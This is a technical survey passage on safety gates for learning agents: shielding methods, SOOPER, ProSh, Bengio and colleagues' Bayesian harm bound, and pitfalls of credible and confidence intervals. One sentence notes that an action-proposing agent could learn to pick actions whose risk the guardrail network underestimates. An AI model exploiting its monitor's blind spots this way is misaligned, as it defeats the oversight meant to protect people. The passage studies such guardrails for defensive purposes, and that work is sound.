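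The agent counts the results of its actions and, by default, recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if some way of continuing would keep the agent safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability in the worst-case environment. If no action passes, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest. Brorholt and colleagues leave past risk out of the calculation to keep it manageable, so the shield does not cap the risk of a whole run.

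They compare two ways of forming the ranges. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a frequentist guarantee. The other, their default, starts from a prior range and moves both ends towards the observed frequency. Suppose the prior range for a transition is 10% to 90%, with a weight of 10 trials, and the transition occurs in 20 of 100 trials. The new range is 19% to 26%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 8% to 32% at 90% confidence for this transition alone, and a wider range when the permitted error is divided among all transitions. The default method needs less data but offers no guarantee after a finite number of trials.

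Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments. In most of them, training with the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations as training with a shield that used the true probabilities. The number of steps the shield looked ahead made a large difference in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives the reward of the final policy and the share of its episodes that were unsafe.

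| Steps ahead | Crossroads reward | Crossroads unsafe | Gravity reward | Gravity unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Each road takes 100 steps, and a shield that looked only 75 steps ahead let the agent choose the dangerous one. A gate that counts risk over only two or three steps, like RCRL's, would be even more likely to miss danger that comes late.

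Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In an environment where the agent must get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%. Brorholt and colleagues observe that updating the shield in effect changes the agent's environment, so its policy has to adapt.

In an aircraft collision task, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, above the nominal limit of 5%. The shield mostly used its fallback. It also kept the agent on a flawed route that looked safe because the agent had a lot of experience with it, much like the lock-in on the slippery grid.

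To counter this problem, the agent ignores the shield on 5% of its steps and picks at random from all actions. In two environments, it missed better routes when the shield also restricted these random choices. But over 100 steps the agent takes five unshielded actions on average, so the shield's limit does not hold during training.

### Carrying the budget forward

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget to divide among the states it might reach next. The method requires known probabilities for everything that affects safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends it to probabilities known only to within a range.

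The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted risk of the whole run. Before each action, it assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state in the worst world. The average of the new budgets in the worst world may not exceed the current budget.

For example, suppose the risk budget is 5% and an action leads to a bridge with probability 20% to 40%, and otherwise to open floor. The agent can assign 11% to the bridge and 1% to the floor, because the average risk at the highest bridge probability is 40% × 11% + 60% × 1%, or exactly 5%. If it reaches the bridge, it may exceed the original 5% limit because it accepted a lower limit on the floor.

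This also avoids the two-room problem. The agent has to divide its 50% budget before a room is chosen at random, for example by assigning 100% to the left and 0% to the right. This gives the shield information about the other path, which an ordinary shield lacks.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is sound, meaning every policy it permits keeps the run's risk within the limit in all of the possible worlds. They also prove that it is optimal, meaning it permits every policy that is safe in all of those worlds. Exact optimality requires exact values for the lowest achievable worst-case risks, and approximate values give approximate optimality. If the shield works with simplified states, their sequence must also identify the true sequence of states. A policy that is safe in the real world but not in the worst possible one stays blocked until more data narrow the ranges.

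In experiments on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid and Pacman, the robust shields met the required safety level. Shields built from single best estimates often failed to meet it with small or moderate amounts of data. The robust shields earned less reward at first, but as the data grew, their reward came close to that of a shield with the true probabilities. In one version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to verify a low risk, so the case for the method depends mainly on the proof.

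### What a frequentist guarantee changes

The soundness result applies to the real world only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, a frequentist method that also takes its limits from Beta distributions. After 100 harmless trials, the upper limit of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 3.62%, compared with 3.59% for the central 95% credible interval from a uniform prior.

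The numbers nearly agree, but the guarantees differ, as they do for confidence and credible intervals in general. A bad prior can't invalidate the frequentist ranges, but those ranges don't give the probability that a particular shield built from a particular dataset is safe.

A Clopper–Pearson interval is guaranteed its stated coverage only if the number of samples is fixed in advance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues meet this condition by sampling every action in a simulator before learning starts. An agent that recomputes its intervals as data arrive needs a further correction, unless it uses a Bayesian posterior and both the prior and the model are right.

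The robust shield also has to divide the permitted error among its ranges, as *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* does among its regions. On the slippery grid, dividing a total error of 5% among up to 10,000 possible transitions raises the upper end of a range after 100 harmless trials from 3.6% to 12.1%. Credible intervals for single transitions would widen in the same way, but posterior sampling avoids dividing the error.

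Neither kind of interval can show from data alone that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either a known transition graph or a known minimum probability for every transition that exists. In a Dirichlet belief, the corresponding assumption is the choice of which next states get a starting count.

### Handing over to a cautious policy

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, tracks a budget without a shield computed over a list of states, so it can handle continuous movement. The designer provides a policy that is safe but performs poorly, perhaps trained in a simulator. The agent follows its own policy only while

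cost so far + γ^t × Q(s, a) < d,

where d is the budget, t is the number of steps taken and γ is the discount factor. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a now and following the cautious policy from then on. If the condition fails, the cautious policy takes over. The check comes before the action, while the cautious policy can still finish within the budget.

Ignoring the discount, suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 10. A familiar action with an estimated future cost of 9 and an uncertainty penalty of 4 brings the total to 23, so it is allowed. An unfamiliar action with the same estimated cost but a penalty of 8 brings the total to 27, so the cautious policy takes over.

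The penalty replaces a search for the worst possible world. At every step, the estimate adds λ‖σ(s, a)‖ to the cost, where σ is the agent's uncertainty about where the action leads. The proof sets

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √k) × β/σ_noise.

C is at least the highest possible cost of one step, k is the number of quantities that describe the state, β is the confidence multiplier, and σ_noise is the size of the random disturbances. With γ = 0.99, k = 4 and β = 3, an uncertainty of 1% of σ_noise adds nearly nine times C to the cost of a step. An agent with this penalty would rarely leave the cautious policy until its model was very precise.

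Under the theorem, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumes a well-calibrated model, normally distributed noise, known limits on how sharply the environment can vary, and a cautious policy that is safe. Ono and colleagues note that a constraint on expected cost is weaker than a limit on the chance of exceeding a budget. If 90% of runs have a cost of 5 and 10% have a cost of 200, the average is 24.5, which is within a budget of 25. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, an accident after 200 steps counts only 13% as much as one at the start.

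SOOPER kept its measured costs within the limits in all five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from an environment with different dynamics. These costs were usually averages over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limits. SOOPER matched or outperformed the other algorithms that stayed within the limits in each task. The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, the car achieved roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy, and its cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

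### Mixing actions instead of blocking them

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) applies the shield to the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. In the paper's opening example, the cost limit is 0.5 and the most rewarding action exceeds it. A classical shield would block that action, but the best safe policy takes it half the time, for an average cost of exactly 0.5.

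ProSh gives the agent a budget to distribute and uses a neural network called the backup critic to estimate the lowest future cost after each action. If the estimated cost of the agent's proposed mixture of actions exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. Ignoring the discount again, suppose the budget is 10, the proposed mixture has an estimated cost of 16, and the safest action has an estimated cost of 4. The shield gives the safest action a weight of (16 − 10)/(16 − 4), or one half, which lowers the average estimated cost to 10.

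ProSh's guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's estimates are never off by more than Δ, the expected cost is at most the starting budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which is as much as the entire cost limit in four of the six test environments. ProSh has no confidence interval that widens where the critic has little data. The proof that the shield preserves the best safe policy covers only deterministic environments.

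In the tests, ProSh stayed within the limit throughout training in two environments and after a short initial period in two others. On a task where a simple robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues class ProSh as unsafe there. The only algorithm they class as safe on that task earned almost no reward.

### What each method needs at the start

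| Method | What the designer must supply | What the method limits |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive shielding | The transition graph and the unsafe states | Risk over a set number of steps from the present state |
| Robust shielding | Samples of every action, and the graph or a minimum transition probability | Risk over the whole run |
| SOOPER | A safe policy and a well-calibrated model | Expected discounted cost of a run |
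| ProSh | An accurate estimate of future cost | Expected discounted cost, plus an allowance for the critic's error |

A designer can realistically provide a transition graph for a robot on a mapped floor by listing the squares next to each square. This is much harder in an open environment, and omitting a transition is dangerous because the shield assigns it a probability of zero, however little data the agent has.

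SOOPER does not need a graph, but someone has to show that its cautious policy is safe before the agent relies on it. In one experiment, the researchers trained that policy on 2 million recorded transitions. A team without such data or a trustworthy simulator would need another way to find a safe policy.

ProSh appears to require the least prior knowledge because it can learn its critic while it runs, but the designer still has to know how large the critic's errors might be. The critic is usually least accurate at the beginning, before it has been trained on many costly outcomes, so the designer can start with a smaller budget to leave room for its errors.

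## Using the worst plausible hypothesis as the bound

Most of these gates use a model of the world whose form is fixed in advance, such as a grid with unknown slip rates, so only the numbers are uncertain. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) allows much broader beliefs. The agent holds a collection of hypotheses, each a complete candidate account of how the world produces observations. One might describe a dry floor, another a wet floor, and a third a floor with a trapdoor. Each hypothesis has its own posterior probability and implies its own risk for any action the agent considers.

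### How an average hides a danger

Bengio and colleagues use the analogy of a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the members average their estimates of an action's risk, the correct member has little influence when in the minority. If they use the highest estimate instead, it can't be lower than the correct member's. Real theories are not equally credible, so the method also has to exclude those that the data have made implausible. Otherwise a single absurd theory could block every action.

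Suppose an agent has four hypotheses about an action.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Risk of the action | Posterior × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The posterior average is the sum of the last column, about 0.07, so a gate that compares it with a 10% ceiling permits the action. But the true risk is four times the ceiling if C is true and nine times the ceiling if D is true. An average below the ceiling therefore does not ensure that the true risk is below it.

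### The bound for independent data

The first method of Bengio and colleagues picks the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and risk, and uses that hypothesis's risk as the bound. In the example this is C, so the bound is 0.40. In symbols, with D for the data, x for the action and its situation, and h* for the true hypothesis, the method chooses

h̃ = the h that maximises P(h | D) × P(harm | x, h, D),

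and the theorem (Proposition 3.3) states that, with probability 1, there is some number of observations N after which

P(harm | x, h*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, h̃, D).

The theorem requires independent observations from one fixed distribution, countably many distinct hypotheses, and a prior above zero for the true one. The posterior on the true hypothesis then approaches 1, so after some point no other hypothesis is more probable. From then on, h̃ can match or exceed the true hypothesis's product of posterior and risk only if its risk is at least as high.

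N depends on the data, and the agent can't tell whether it has reached N. If D is the true hypothesis in the example, the bound of 0.40 is less than half the real risk. The theorem allows this because the true hypothesis is not yet the most probable one.

The true hypothesis overtakes a rival sooner when their predictions differ more. With each observation, the log ratio of its posterior probability to the rival's rises on average by a fixed amount, the relative entropy, which measures how far apart the two predictions are. Suppose an action causes harm on 5% of trials, and a rival hypothesis puts this at 1%. The average gain is then 0.041 per trial. If the rival starts out 100 times as probable as the truth, the average log ratio reaches zero after about 112 trials. An agent that ran those trials itself would cause harm about five or six times.

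An agent that learns while it acts also breaks the independence assumption, because its past observations affect its actions and therefore what it observes next.

### The plausible set

For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues define a set of plausible hypotheses with a parameter α between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable. The hypothesis in position n belongs to the set if

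P(h_n | D) ≥ α × [P(h_1 | D) + … + P(h_n | D)].

A hypothesis is in the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total of posteriors, including its own. For A, B, C and D, the posterior divided by the running total is 1, 0.33, 0.082 and 0.02 respectively. The bound is the highest risk that any hypothesis in the set assigns to the action.

The second theorem (Proposition 4.5) states that if

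α < δ × P(h*),

where P(h*) is the prior on the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P(harm | x, h*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, h, D) among the plausible hypotheses.

The last column of the table shows the guaranteed probability if each of the four hypotheses started with a prior of one quarter.

| α | Plausible hypotheses | Bound | Guaranteed probability |
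|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 0.40 | 80% |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 96% |

The designer doesn't know which hypothesis is true and so doesn't know P(h*). To be safe, the designer has to choose an α that suits the smallest prior of any hypothesis that might be true.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for dependent data. It equals the highest product of posterior and risk divided by δ × P(h*). In the example, with δ = 5%, it is 0.032/0.0125, or 2.56, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The plausible set gives a bound of 0.90 at the same confidence, which is informative, but a gate would still block the action.

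### Why the truth stays in the set

The proof tracks W = 1/P(h* | D), the reciprocal of the posterior probability of the true hypothesis h*. W rises whenever the data count against h*. When the data come from h*, W is a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value is never higher than its current value.

For example, suppose an alarm has a 20% chance of sounding under the true hypothesis and a 60% chance under a rival, and each hypothesis has a posterior of 1/2, so W = 2. If the alarm sounds, the posterior on the truth falls to 1/4 and W rises to 4. If it stays silent, the posterior rises to 2/3 and W falls to 1.5. The expected value of W is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, the same as before.

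By Ville's inequality, from 1939, a nonnegative supermartingale has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising to twenty times its current value, an investor could expect to profit by buying now and selling at that point, but nobody can expect to profit from holding a supermartingale. The posterior on the truth therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below one twentieth of its prior.

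In general, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior on the truth never falls below δ × P(h*). The running total in the definition of the plausible set can't exceed 1, so every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is in the set. So if α is below δ × P(h*), then with that same probability the truth always stays in the set, and the highest risk in the set is always at least the true risk.

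Without further assumptions, the factor δ can hardly be improved. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 10% and assigns the first observation a probability of 5%. Its only rival assigns that observation a probability of 100%, and the two make identical predictions afterwards. If the observation occurs, the posterior on the true hypothesis falls to 0.55%, close to the limit of 0.5%, and stays there.

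### What the guarantee covers

The bound is calculated with Bayesian methods but has a frequentist guarantee. If the true hypothesis has a high enough prior for the chosen α, the bound holds in at least a fraction 1 − δ of repeated runs. This guarantee covers all times and actions together, so the agent can check the bound any number of times, whereas RCRL's guarantee applies to each bound separately.

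This lets the gate limit the risk of a whole run. If the gate permits only actions whose bound is at most c, the chance of any harm in T steps is at most δ + T × c. With δ = 5%, c = 0.2% and T = 25, the limit is 10%.

However, δ is a share of all runs, not of the runs in which the agent acts. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) draws this distinction for a similar rule, which permits an action only if every causal graph still under consideration predicts a benefit. If a gate permits a drastic action in only 6% of runs, a failure rate of 5% over all runs would still allow the action to be too dangerous in five of every six runs where the agent takes it.

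### Less cautious than the average

The worst plausible case can be a less cautious bound than the average. At α = 0.1, the bound in the example is 0.05 and the average is 0.07, because the bound excludes C and D while the average gives them some weight. A gate with a 6% ceiling would therefore permit the action if it used the bound and refuse it if it used the average.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior of 50% and predicts a risk of 1%, while fifty others have posteriors of 1% each and predict a risk of 90%. At α = 0.05 only the first is in the plausible set, because each of the others makes up less than 2% of the running total. The bound is 1%, although half the posterior supports a risk of 90% and the average risk is 45.5%. A quantile of the posterior would reveal the danger, because it adds the posteriors of the fifty hypotheses together.

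This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a smaller α when the prior is spread over many hypotheses. But a designer who chooses α by trial and error could make the bound miss a danger by splitting it into fifty slightly different hypotheses. One precaution would be to permit an action only if both the bound and the average are below the ceiling.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a small problem with ten arms. At the start of each episode, every arm receives a random list of ten zeros and ones, which the agent can see. One more list of the same kind is hidden from the agent. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its own list and the hidden list have a one, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and updates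 this belief after every reward. It chooses among arms with the softmax rule.

If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about 4, an estimate of the best arm's average reward over all possible lists. Pulling an arm therefore causes an explosion about half the time if its average reward is 4, roughly one time in seven if it is 3, and roughly one time in fifty if it is 2. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

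An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. The agent has no fallback, so the episode also ends if the gate blocks every arm. The researchers compared four gates at several ceilings, averaging deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes.

| What the gate compares with the ceiling | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| Risk under the true hidden list ("cheating") | Almost no deaths at low ceilings, many at 10% |
| Posterior average | No deaths at low ceilings, frequent deaths at higher ones, and usually less reward than the cheating gate |
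| Risk under the hypothesis with the highest product | Few deaths and little reward |
| Highest risk in the plausible set | Depends strongly on α |

With a 10% ceiling, the deaths under the cheating gate come from repeated pulls. An arm with a 2% risk of exploding per pull has about a 40% chance of exploding within 25 pulls.

When α was close to 1, the plausible set contained little more than the most probable list, so the gate rarely blocked an arm and deaths were frequent. The extra risk brought more reward until, at a ceiling of 10%, explosions ended so many episodes early that a high α began to reduce reward. When α was close to 0, the gate blocked nearly everything, even at higher ceilings, and both deaths and reward were low. Middle values of α performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

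### The price of a 95% guarantee

With 1,024 equally likely lists, the true list has a prior probability of about 0.001. A 95% guarantee therefore needs α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At that setting, every list is in the plausible set before the first pull. The worst case for an arm is a hidden list that has a one wherever the arm does, which makes the arm's average reward equal to its number of ones. Under a 10% ceiling, only an arm with two ones or fewer can pass. About 57% of episodes would end before the first pull because none of the ten arms has so few.

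The rule based on the highest product gives the same result at the first pull, because all the posteriors are equal and only the risks differ. This helps explain why Bengio and colleagues found it about as conservative as the plausible set with a low α, even though the experiment violates its assumptions.

The intermediate values of α that performed about as well as the average were almost certainly too high for the theorem to guarantee anything. The guaranteed probability is 1 − α/P(h*), which reaches zero at α = 0.001. At that value, the set still starts with nearly every list. At α = 0.1, it starts with only ten of the 1,024 lists, and an arbitrary tie-break decides which ten because all are equally probable. A gate like this may work well in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

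In a separate test without the theorem's guarantee, the agent pulled arms at random, with no gate and no explosions, and Bengio and colleagues counted how often the bound was above the true risk. For larger α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The bound succeeded mainly on less dangerous arms, so the overall success rate overstated how well it worked on the arms that a gate most needs to block.

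### If no hypothesis is true

In the bandit experiment, the truth was always one of the 1,024 lists. Both theorems depend on this condition, and that dependence is the main objection in a forum critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*. If the true hypothesis has no prior weight, the harm bound provides no guarantee, not even an approximate one. The critique also argues that the reasoning is circular, because confirming that some hypothesis models the world well enough to predict harm is much the same as solving the original safety problem. This is persuasive for an agent in an open environment, but less so for a narrow machine whose designers can list the ways it might fail.

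Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Every extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, and every extra tail does the same for the second. After 1,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which puts the odds at about 370,000 to 1 in favour of one of the two false hypotheses. With further tosses, the posterior keeps moving from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other and never settles. If one hypothesis implied that an action was safe and the other that it was dangerous, the gate would switch between allowing and blocking the action each time.

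They note that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy. That helps predict ordinary observations, but a hypothesis can fit those well and still be wrong about a rare harm.

The theorems also require a countable collection of hypotheses. The usual prior for a single action is uniform over every risk from 0 to 1, which gives each exact value a probability of zero, so the theorems don't cover it. A designer could limit the hypotheses to a thousand evenly spaced risk values, but the true risk would then almost certainly fall between two of them.

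### Making room for the truth

One reply is to make the collection of hypotheses so broad that it must include the truth. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a blog post from February 2024, Bengio suggests giving each hypothesis a prior proportional to 2^(−L), where L is its description length in bits. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, still assume that the collection contains a correct model. They argue this is reasonable because their hypotheses can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model.

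A broader collection of hypotheses, however, leaves less prior probability for the true one. A hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of roughly 8 × 10^(−31). A 95% guarantee then needs α below 4 × 10^(−32), and a realistic scientific theory would need a far smaller α.

Where data can distinguish the hypotheses, this is less of a drawback than it seems. In the earlier case, where the true risk is 5% and the rival estimate is 1%, the rival's posterior will typically have fallen below even that tiny fraction of the truth's after about 1,750 trials, if both hypotheses start out equally probable. But no amount of data can remove a rival that matches the truth on everything the agent has observed and differs only on an action nobody has tried.

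Alternatively, Bengio and colleagues propose looking for bounds that need only partial explanations. People planning something dangerous think cautiously through what could go wrong without modeling the whole world. A bound of this kind might not need any single hypothesis to be right about everything, but finding one remains among the paper's open problems.

### No limit on overcaution

The theorems keep the bound from being too low, but they don't keep it from being far too high. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems. A simple hypothesis can fit any amount of data and still imply that a harmless action is dangerous. As long as that hypothesis stays in the plausible set, the gate blocks the action, which prevents the agent from gathering the evidence against the hypothesis.

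They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. In the example with hypotheses A to D, the bound at α = 0.01 is 0.90. Suppose a mentor takes the action once in the same situation and no harm follows. Under D, this outcome had only a 10% chance, so D's posterior falls to 0.2% and it drops out of the set, which lowers the bound to 0.40. After five harmless demonstrations, C has also dropped out and the bound is 0.05.

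### From an oracle to a trained predictor

The "oracle" in the paper's title is a machine that works out the posterior over all the hypotheses and the risk under each one. Building it is arguably the hardest part of the proposal. The computer could check all 1,024 lists in the bandit experiment, but nobody can check every theory of the world that might be relevant to an action. According to Bengio and colleagues, finding the plausible set is even harder than approximating the posterior.

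They propose solving this with amortised inference, which means training a neural network in advance to estimate posterior probabilities so that it can answer quickly when the gate needs a decision. To find a cautious hypothesis, they suggest using sampling methods that concentrate on the strongest candidates. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues that such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power alone. More computing power could therefore make the gate safer, although in most accounts of AI catastrophe it increases the danger.

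A trained network will still make errors, so Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add a margin. If the network's estimate is within 2 percentage points of the true posterior probability, a gate with a 5% ceiling should permit an action only when the estimate is below 3%. They leave measuring the error to future work. A margin based on typical errors may also be too small, because the agent proposing actions could learn to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates most. Bengio and colleagues list this danger among their open problems.

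The 2026 design also estimates a different quantity from the earlier one. Its network approximates the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over hypotheses. The guardrail withholds an output if its estimated log-odds of harm exceed those of giving no answer by more than a margin. For example, if the risk is 1% without an answer and 3% with one, the log-odds rise by about 1.1. The margin allows for errors in computing the average, but not for the possibility that a minority hypothesis is true.

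The main theorem of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concerns a different danger, that training might produce a network that systematically understates harm. The theorem shows that the probability of this is at most the largest share of such networks at any level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both the share and the factor are small. The theorem doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which a cautious bound on risk is meant to guard against.

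The work is still theoretical. The paper sets out requirements for turning raw text into suitable training data but gives no completed algorithm. LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, expects to use the finished system as a guardrail on other AI systems.

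## When the interval is wrong

The coverage of an interval is how often it contains the true value over repeated use. A 95% credible interval has 95% coverage on average over the prior. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves this by averaging over true values drawn from the prior and data generated from them. The posterior probability that the interval contains the true value is 95% for any data, so the average over all possible data is also 95%. But an agent faces only one set of true risks. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) points out that, unless the prior is uniform, a credible interval covers some true values more often than stated and others less often.

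### A confident prior about a rare harm

Suppose a simulator has run an action 998 times without harm, and the designer counts these runs as real trials. Adding them to a uniform prior gives a Beta(1, 999) prior, with a mean risk of 0.1% and a 95% upper bound of 0.30%. The action's true risk in the real world is 1%. The table shows how often the 95% bound would be at or above the true risk after a fixed number of real trials.

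| Real trials | Coverage with the confident prior | Coverage with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 77% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 95% |

Intervals from the confident prior still have 95% coverage on average. The prior assigns a probability of only about 1 in 23,000 to a risk of 1% or more, so intervals that miss the true risk in that range hardly affect the average. A gate with a ceiling of 0.5% would permit the action from the start. In about three runs out of four, it would block the action after the second accident, so the evidence that corrects the prior comes from real harm.

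*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) proposes a remedy for priors that don't express real knowledge. Its algorithm searches for the parameter values at which a credible region performs worst, and adjusts the region's stated confidence so that it holds even there. The paper shows that a procedure with the right coverage for every fixed true value also has the right coverage on average over any prior, if the model of the data is correct.

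The false confidence theorem shows that when the true value is fixed, a Bayesian posterior will often give high probability to some false claims. For example, if the true risk is 1%, the claim that it lies outside the range from 0.99% to 1.01% is false. Yet with a uniform prior, the posterior probability of that claim after 100 trials is above 99%, whatever the results. This example is harmless because a gate never tests such a narrow range. The confident prior causes a more serious error, because it makes the false claim that the risk is below the ceiling look nearly certain.

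### When more data do not help

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, and credible intervals come to agree with confidence intervals. The theorem requires that the model be correct, have a fixed number of parameters and meet certain smoothness conditions, and that the prior give some weight to values around the truth. The table shows how slow this can be. Relative to the width of the interval, the prior's influence shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of trials.

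Data can't correct a prior that gives the true risk and its neighbourhood zero probability, or a wrong belief about an action the gate never lets the agent try. In the 1960s the statistician David Freedman also showed that the posterior can settle on a wrong distribution if an observation has infinitely many possible outcomes, even when the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of the true one. This can't happen with a finite number of outcomes, as on the slippery grid. For larger collections of hypotheses, Bengio and colleagues call it "a delicate problem" to determine which truths the posterior will converge to.

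A posterior can approach the truth and still have useless intervals. *Nonparametric Bayesian analysis of the compound Poisson prior for support boundary recovery* (2018) examines a model that represents an unknown curve by flat steps. If the true curve slopes, the interval can shrink faster than the error caused by the steps, and its coverage falls to zero as data accumulate. To restore coverage, the designer would have to widen the interval by a factor that grows with the sample size. A gate that learns how risk varies across an environment could have the same problem if its model is too simple to capture that variation.

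### Choosing the actions whose risk looks lowest

Suppose an agent considers 100 actions, all with a risk slightly above the ceiling, and each upper bound has a 5% chance of being too low. About five actions will pass the gate, and if the errors are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. Every action that passes is too dangerous, even though about 95% of the bounds are correct.

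The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the permitted error equally among the bounds, as the robust shield does among its ranges. Each of the 100 bounds then needs 99.95% confidence.

Repeated checking causes a similar problem, because a bound that the agent recomputes after every trial has many opportunities to fall below the ceiling by chance. A confidence sequence avoids this by using a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, however often the agent checks. One construction uses the same reasoning as Bengio and colleagues' time-uniform bound. At the true risk, the ratio of the prior density to the posterior density starts at 1 and on average neither rises nor falls. By Ville's inequality, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. After each trial, the agent can therefore use the risk values whose ratio is below 20 as its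 interval.

With a uniform prior and n harmless trials, the upper end of this interval is 1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n). After 100 trials it is 7.3%, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary bound. The table shows the effect of both corrections.

| What the 95% guarantee covers | Harmless trials for a bound below 1% |
|---|---|
| One action, checked once | 298 |
| 100 actions, each checked once | 756 |
| One action, checked after every trial | 984 |
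| 100 actions, each checked after every trial | 1,483 |

The confidence sequence also remains valid if the prior is wrong, because a bad prior only makes the interval wider. But the interval always starts at the full range from 0 to 1, so the agent loses the head start a good prior would otherwise give it.

### Does a Bayesian need these corrections?

Many Bayesians argue that the interval stays valid regardless of why the agent stopped collecting data or how many other actions it considered, because the posterior depends only on the data and the prior. In support of this view, Liu and colleagues show that if the prior is correct, the guarantee also covers hypotheses that someone picks after seeing the data.

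Suppose half of all actions have a 1% risk and half have a 10% risk, the ceiling is 5%, and the agent knows these proportions. After 32 harmless trials, the posterior probability that an action has the 10% risk is 4.5%, so the gate permits it. Among all the actions that pass this way, 4.5% have the 10% risk, however many actions the agent tests.

Suppose that 99% of actions are dangerous but the agent still believes half are. Under the same rule, 82% of the actions it admits are dangerous. An agent with the correct prior would have required 80 harmless trials. The Bayesian argument is therefore sound when the prior matches the population the actions come from, and an agent that searches widely for something that passes depends heavily on that match.

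A hierarchical prior can help, because the proportion of dangerous actions becomes another unknown to estimate from all the actions together. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) describes how this kind of prior gets closer to the true distribution over a series of studies. Such a prior works best when the actions are comparable, so a thousand gentle movements provide a poor prior for the first violent one.

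### Trials that fail together

Even a correct prior can't rescue a wrong model of the data. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* uses a model with two numbers, the overall probability of failure x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The chance of n tests without a failure is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1).

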